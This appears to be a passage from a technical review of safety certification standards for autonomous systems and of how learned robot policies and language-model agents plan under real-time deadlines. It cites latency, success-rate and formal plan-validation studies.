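Safety standards do not require fault-free machines. *Knowledge and skills requirements for the software design and testing* (2019) explains that a functionally safe system stays safe, or at least limits the harm, when faults occur. It also notes that DO-178, which covers airborne software, is formally guidance, but authorities treat it as a standard.

The current version, DO-178C, requires more evidence for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Developers must trace requirements to code and tests, and for the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect its result. Developers must also verify data the software relies on, such as a stored table. For an on-line planner, they must first turn a vague aim such as "find a good route" into testable requirements.

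ASTM F3269 describes an approach much like Simplex for aircraft functions that are too complex to verify in the usual way. Developers can then concentrate their evidence on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

ISO 26262 is the main functional safety standard for road vehicles. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes it as an adaptation of the general standard IEC 61508. ISO updated ISO 26262 in 2018 to keep up with new technologies. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, and a fault in a stored table or a planner's program can cause such a hazard.

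ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a vehicle may hit a child who runs faster than its planner's model allows, even though the planner works as designed. UL 4600 calls for developers of self-driving vehicles to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Developers choose the technical methods, so they can use a proof about a stored plan, a run-time check or both.

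Newer documents deal with machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for learned functions that assist people or work with them. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. For road vehicles, *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (2020) criticized ISO 26262 for not defining how developers could apply AI safely. ISO published a separate specification on that subject, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. A search planner with no learned parts still depends mainly on the older standards.

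### Whether the standards fit autonomous systems

In *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), Sifakis argues that ISO 26262 and DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, cannot be used for autonomous systems because the standards require strict predictability. He adds that they also demand conclusive evidence from a rigorous design method. Such evidence is hard to provide for autonomous systems because designers struggle to turn high-level goals into precise requirements and to build faithful models, and must treat learned components as black boxes.

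He does not want regulators to ask for less evidence. He objects that manufacturers certify their own self-driving cars and that some consider a very large number of tests sufficient. He fears that commercial pressure will lead authorities to accept this, and calls for new standards and certification by independent bodies.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* partly agrees with this criticism. It argues that existing standards pay too little attention to uncertainty and autonomy, and that autonomous systems whose functions evolve have a much more iterative life cycle than conventional products.

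*Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) gives a more favourable assessment of ISO 26262 and recommends it even for drones, which are outside its original scope. The paper acknowledges that autonomous functions are hard to verify, but argues that the standard gives developers a common vocabulary, method and set of documents, and encourages them to use state-of-the-art techniques. This helps engineers organise the evidence, but they still need a way to obtain it for a planner that reacts to situations nobody listed.

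Sifakis's objection is strongest when safety depends on the on-line planner itself. If a small monitor and a stored fallback are enough to keep the vehicle safe, developers can apply the existing standards to those parts. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that fallback controllers must satisfy the safety-integrity levels in ISO 26262 or the corresponding requirements in DO-178C. It also says that neither standard was written for vehicles that rely on remote computers for part of their control, and that nobody has yet worked out how to certify the handover between remote and on-board control.

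## Learned policies and language-model planners under deadlines

Sifakis describes AI systems as opaque and unpredictable, yet many newer robots and software agents use large neural networks to choose their actions. Some of these networks work like stored plans and others like on-line planners, so designers must make the same trade-offs between time, memory and coverage.

### A trained policy as a stored plan

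A designer who trains a network to control a robot does the planning in advance. Training adjusts the network's weights until its actions match human demonstrations or earn a high reward. At run time, the robot only has to pass its sensor readings through the network, much as an aircraft does with the compressed ACAS Xu tables.

A learned policy does nearly the same amount of computation for each decision. For example, the vision-language-action model π0.5 turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot's arms by refining random numbers in a fixed number of passes. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports a delay of 76 milliseconds with five passes.

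Some designs save time by varying the amount of computation. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes DeeR-VLA, which can predict an action at every layer and skips the remaining layers once two consecutive predictions nearly agree. This lowers the average time, but a difficult decision may still need every layer, so a designer with a hard deadline has to reserve time for the whole network. Even a fixed amount of computation can vary in how long it takes on a graphics processor or over a wireless link.

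It is much harder to find out which situations a trained policy covers. An engineer can list the states that a table leaves out, but a network returns an action for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, tested three vision-language-action models on simulated tasks. All three succeeded about 97% of the time with the objects in their usual places. The researchers then varied the starting position of the basket, plate or cabinet, which barely moved, and gave the models no delay:

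| Task | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a package into a basket | 93.0% | 83.0% | 52.0% |
| Set a bowl down on a plate | 93.5% | 74.0% | 56.0% |
| Pick up a bowl from a cabinet | 98.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Open a drawer | 94.5% | 81.0% | 69.5% |

GR00T failed at nearly half of the new plate positions, which no one could have predicted from its 97% score. These models also lack the "cannot handle" signal that Jonsson and Bäckström require of a strongly rejection-complete plan, so the robot has no cue to start a fallback.

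### Running one short plan while computing the next

Robot arms often need a new command every 20 milliseconds, which is less time than these models take to run. Black, Galliker and Levine cite a model with seven billion parameters that still took at least 321 milliseconds per run after an earlier effort to speed it up. Designers therefore use action chunking, in which each run produces a short sequence of actions. π0.5 produces 50 actions per run, enough for one second.

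In the simplest schedule, which is synchronous, the robot executes part of a chunk, stops, and waits for the next one. If it keeps moving while the model runs, the new chunk may not fit the old one. For example, the old chunk might take the arm over an obstacle while the new one takes it underneath. Switching halfway causes a violent jerk, and averaging the two chunks could steer the arm into the obstacle.

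Black, Galliker and Levine's method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. With the communication delay included, a run takes about six control steps. Suppose the robot starts a new run after every 25 actions:

1. The program takes a new camera image and starts the model while the robot continues with the old chunk.
2. It fixes the first six actions of the new chunk to match the old one, because the robot will have executed them by the time the run ends.
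3. It steers the next 19 actions towards the old chunk, with less and less weight, so that the model can still correct them.
4. The model generates the last 25 actions freely.
5. When the run ends, the robot switches to the new chunk at its seventh action.

When the model starts a run, the robot still has 25 old actions left, so the model must finish within half a second. The program predicts the next delay from the longest recent one, but that measurement is not a proven bound. If something changes just after the camera takes an image, the next image comes 25 steps later and the resulting chunk takes another six steps, so the robot can take up to 0.62 seconds to respond.

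Black, Galliker and Levine compared the schedules in 480 trials on six household and workshop tasks, such as folding shirts and plugging in a network cable. They also added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking worked as well with the added delays as without them, while the synchronous robot's rate of progress fell steadily as the delay grew. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the robot shake so much with either added delay that its protective stop was triggered.

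Matching the two chunks lengthens each run from 76 to 97 milliseconds. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, removed this extra time by simulating the delay during training, so that the model learns to continue from actions already under way. Robots that built boxes and made espresso performed as well and as fast as they had with the matching step.

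### When the target keeps moving

Most of those household objects stay still while the model runs. Wen, Xu and colleagues made the target move at 10 centimetres per second. With a 100-millisecond delay and synchronous execution, π0.5's success at setting a bowl on a moving plate fell from 71.5% to 40.5%, while its success at picking up a moving bowl fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%.

The plate task suffers more because the bowl has to land within about 3 centimetres of the right place, and the plate moves 2 centimetres during a further 200 milliseconds between image and action. Tasks such as dropping a package into a moving basket allow larger errors, but the robot falls behind the basket each time it pauses. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, letting the robot move while the model ran raised π0.5's success on this task from 48.5% to 81.5%, but GR00T's only from 30% to 32%.

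Wen, Xu and colleagues also calculate how old the image is, on average, when the robot acts on it. If the robot executes *H* actions from each chunk and the delay is *L* control steps, the average age under synchronous execution is

(*H* − 1)/2 + *L* steps.

If the model instead starts a new run as soon as the last one ends, and the robot always switches to the newest chunk, the average age is (3*L* − 1)/2 steps. With five actions per chunk, steps of 50 milliseconds and a delay of one step, this reduces the average age from 150 to 50 milliseconds. With a delay of four steps, the average age falls only from 300 to 275 milliseconds. The robot also has to run the model much more often, up to 20 times a second when the delay is one step.

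The same policy can therefore perform very differently depending on the computer that runs it. These are the measured results for π0.5 with a plate moving at 7.5 centimetres per second, using the best schedule for each system:

| Where the model runs | Delay | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated nearby computer, over Wi-Fi | 37.8 ms | 95.0% |
| Computer on the robot | 72.8 ms | 84.5% |
| Shared server over 5G, five runs a second | 42.9 ms | 82.0% |
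| Distant server, slow connection | 217.9 ms | 41.5% |

A test of the policy alone would miss these differences. The evidence has to cover the processor, the network and the schedule as well.

### Pairing a slow model with a fast one

Another approach splits the robot's controller into two networks. A large model interprets the scene and plans at a low rate, and a small one turns its guidance into movements at a high rate. Designers often call them System 2 and System 1, after the psychological distinction between deliberate and intuitive thinking.

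Suppose the slow model takes 200 milliseconds and restarts as soon as it finishes. Its guidance is then between 200 and 400 milliseconds old whenever the fast model uses it. The fast model can correct for a cup that has slid a few centimetres, because it gets fresh sensor readings. But if someone takes the cup away, the fast model may be unable to choose a suitable action and could need a new plan from the slow model. Black, Galliker and Levine note that this design limits the size of the fast model and needs its own training method.

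The arrangement resembles CIRCA and Remote Agent, which also kept slow planning out of the fast control loop. But CIRCA's planner proved, within its model, that the stored reactions would prevent every failure in time. Training a fast network gives no such proof, so a network that runs a hundred times a second will react quickly but may choose the wrong reaction.

### Language models in games that do not wait

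A language model that reasons before acting is closer to an on-line planner. It writes out its reasoning in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and harder problems usually take more tokens. In most tests, the environment doesn't change while the model reasons.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses three games, in which a language model crosses a busy road, steers a snake towards food, or cooks with a partner. The game advances each time the model has produced a set number of tokens. If the model has not chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

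An agent that reasoned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game allowed 32,000 tokens per step, but 0.05 when it allowed 4,000. In Snake, the snake had moved by the time the agent finished planning, so the plan could send it into a wall. An agent that answered within every step scored the same at all game speeds, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

Stopping the reasoning early did not help, because the model usually had no valid action ready. In this respect it behaved like a contract algorithm rather than an interruptible one. Wen, Ye and colleagues therefore ran two models in parallel. One reasons for as long as it needs. The other must answer before the step ends but can read the first model's unfinished reasoning. The combination, AgileThinker, scored 0.90 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.58 with 4,000.

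At the measured speed of about 0.047 seconds per token, a 4,000-token step takes more than three minutes, which is long for a physical machine. In a repeat of the test with a real clock and six minutes per step, the combination again did best in all three games.

A model can also learn to allow for the clock. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a model with four billion parameters on two games, Snake and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road. They let it see each new state of the game while it was still reasoning, and gradually shortened the steps from 1,600 tokens to the target length. They then measured how much reward each agent lost when the steps shrank from 400 tokens to 50:

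| Training | Loss on familiar tasks | Loss on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | at least 97% | at least 97% |
| Reasoning cut off at a fixed length | 43% | 54% |
| The game runs while the model reasons | 18% | 31% |

AgileThinker did poorly in this comparison, earning an average of 18% of the available reward on new tasks. Its steps were much shorter than in the original experiment, and both of its models came from an agent that had trained in games that waited for it to act. Adding a fast model may therefore help little if neither model has learned to act under time pressure.

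### Letting a model write the stored plan

A language model can also do its reasoning before the task starts. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of playing 34 computer games, with 170 tasks, from the screen image alone. The games ran continuously and accepted an action every 200 milliseconds.

In one approach, a model with two billion parameters chose actions during play and kept acting from a queue while it reasoned. If each reply takes *L* seconds, the queue must hold at least *L* seconds of actions when the model starts reasoning, and the reply must add at least another *L* seconds of actions. The model therefore has to plan at least 2*L* seconds ahead. With a three-second delay, the actions it adds take effect three to six seconds after the image they are based on.

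In the other approach, a larger model wrote a program, watched recordings of the program playing, and revised it between attempts. During play, the program read the screen and chose every action without calling the model. A program that chooses an action within 200 milliseconds can respond to every new image.

The programs achieved 47.8% of the possible progress on average, compared with 30.9% for the model that acted during play. The comparison favours the programs because each of their scores is the best of up to eight one-minute attempts, while the acting model had a single three-minute attempt. Model size probably does not explain the gap, because on a subset of 31 tasks the larger model did no better than the small one when acting during play, and the programs beat the larger model on 20 of those tasks.

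Wen, Ye and colleagues had less success with programs. Their agent wrote code during the game, and this helped it cross the road but worked less well than choosing actions directly in the other two games. Qiu and colleagues gave their model time to test and correct the code, which is the main advantage of preparing a plan in advance. Engineers can also read such a program, bound its running time and test it on recorded images before it is used. But a program that makes 47.8% progress on average still fails often, and one that works in eight attempts may fail in a situation those attempts didn't include.

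Agents that repeatedly handle similar requests can turn successful plans into templates instead of writing programs. Suppose planning from scratch takes 30 seconds, finding and filling in a template takes two seconds, and 70% of requests match a template. The average time falls from 30 seconds to 11, but the worst case rises to 32 because the agent searches the templates before it starts planning.

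Such a cache can also return the wrong plan. A request to move an infectious patient to another ward looks much like a request to move any other patient, so the agent may retrieve a plan that ignores isolation rules. If 5% of the matches are wrong, the agent retrieves an unsuitable plan for 3.5% of all requests and acts on it sooner than it would have acted on a new one.

### Checking plans against a formal model

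Most tests of language-model agents record only whether the agent finished its task, so a run can count as a success even if the agent broke a rule on the way. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) instead checked every action against a hidden model of the task. Its 50 tasks, described in ordinary language, included stacking blocks, assigning work to servers and moving hospital patients between beds.

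Language models were tested in two ways. Off line, the model reads the task and returns a complete plan, which the validator VAL then checks. On line, the model acts one step at a time. It can inspect the current state or change it, and an action that is impossible in that state ends the run. "On line" here refers only to acting step by step. Nothing changes the state except the model's actions, so there is no deadline.

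GPT-4o achieved the best results in both settings, completing 77.5% of the solvable tasks off-line and 40% on-line. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that the on-line version is no harder when the agent has enough steps, because it can read the whole description, make a complete plan and then carry it out. The lower on-line result must therefore come from how the agent works rather than from the task.

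The agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks. Reviewing each proposed action in a separate call to the same model did not help, because the review relied on the same history and could not inspect the state. The researchers suggest that a sound validator should intercept impossible actions before the agent executes them, but nobody has tested whether these agents would then recover.

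The study also included ten unsolvable tasks, which models identified as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts, or about 9%. This may be the most worrying result for safety-critical agents, because a planner that keeps trying to solve such a task cannot signal that the system needs a fallback.

All four models were older and had not been trained in long reasoning, and each ran only once per task with each method. Newer models may do much better, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The difference between planning in full and acting step by step is more useful because it shows that designers need to test the two separately.

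### Sifakis's critique

Sifakis argues that prediction and planning are a critical weakness of AI agents because they plan only for static environments, where a plan is a fixed sequence of actions. He says that methods that explore several lines of reasoning do so within an unchanging problem and cannot produce plans that react to outside events in real time. He also argues that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good results, can help with transient goals but cannot secure invariant ones, such as never colliding.

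The recent experiments differ in whether the world waits for the agent:

| Work | What happens while the model computes |
|---|---|
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | nothing; the task is turn-based |
| Wen, Ye and colleagues | the game advances every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, or every six minutes |
| Schneider and colleagues | the game advances every 50 to 400 tokens |
| Qiu and colleagues | the game runs continuously |
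| Wen, Xu and colleagues | the target moves during a simulated delay |

The results without a clock neither support nor refute Sifakis's claim about real-time reactions. The agent that scored 0.05 under time pressure fits his description well, since it followed plans for a situation that had passed. But the models that Schneider and colleagues trained changed their decisions as new observations arrived, and the programs in Qiu and colleagues' study chose each action based on what was on the screen. Those programs, which a language model wrote, are policies rather than fixed sequences of actions. Sifakis's claim that such systems cannot plan for a changing environment is therefore too strong, although their success rates are far below what a safety-critical machine needs.

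Sifakis's argument about safety goals is stronger. Reinforcement learning, like the sampling planner that Kearns and colleagues analysed, aims for the best average result, so it may accept a small risk of collision if the penalty is finite. Suppose a shortcut earns one extra point but carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of collision, and the penalty for a collision is 500 points. The expected loss from collisions is half a point, less than the point gained, so the agent learns to take the shortcut. With a penalty of 2,000 points, it would avoid that shortcut but still take one with a 1-in-10,000 risk. Training can also miss dangerous states, and Sifakis cites research showing that agents may break safety rules in states they have not encountered before.

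The experiments with a clock don't resolve this objection, because they report average rewards, progress or success rates rather than guarantees. However, the objection applies only to the learned policy itself, since a shield or a verified backup controller can enforce an invariant goal whatever the policy outputs, as long as the check runs fast enough.

Action chunking may make such a check easier, because the program has the next half-second of movements before the robot makes them. The check still needs an environment model to predict what those movements will do. It may be hardest to build where these policies are most useful, because designers often choose vision-language-action models for kitchens, workshops and other places where an accurate environment model is hard to write.
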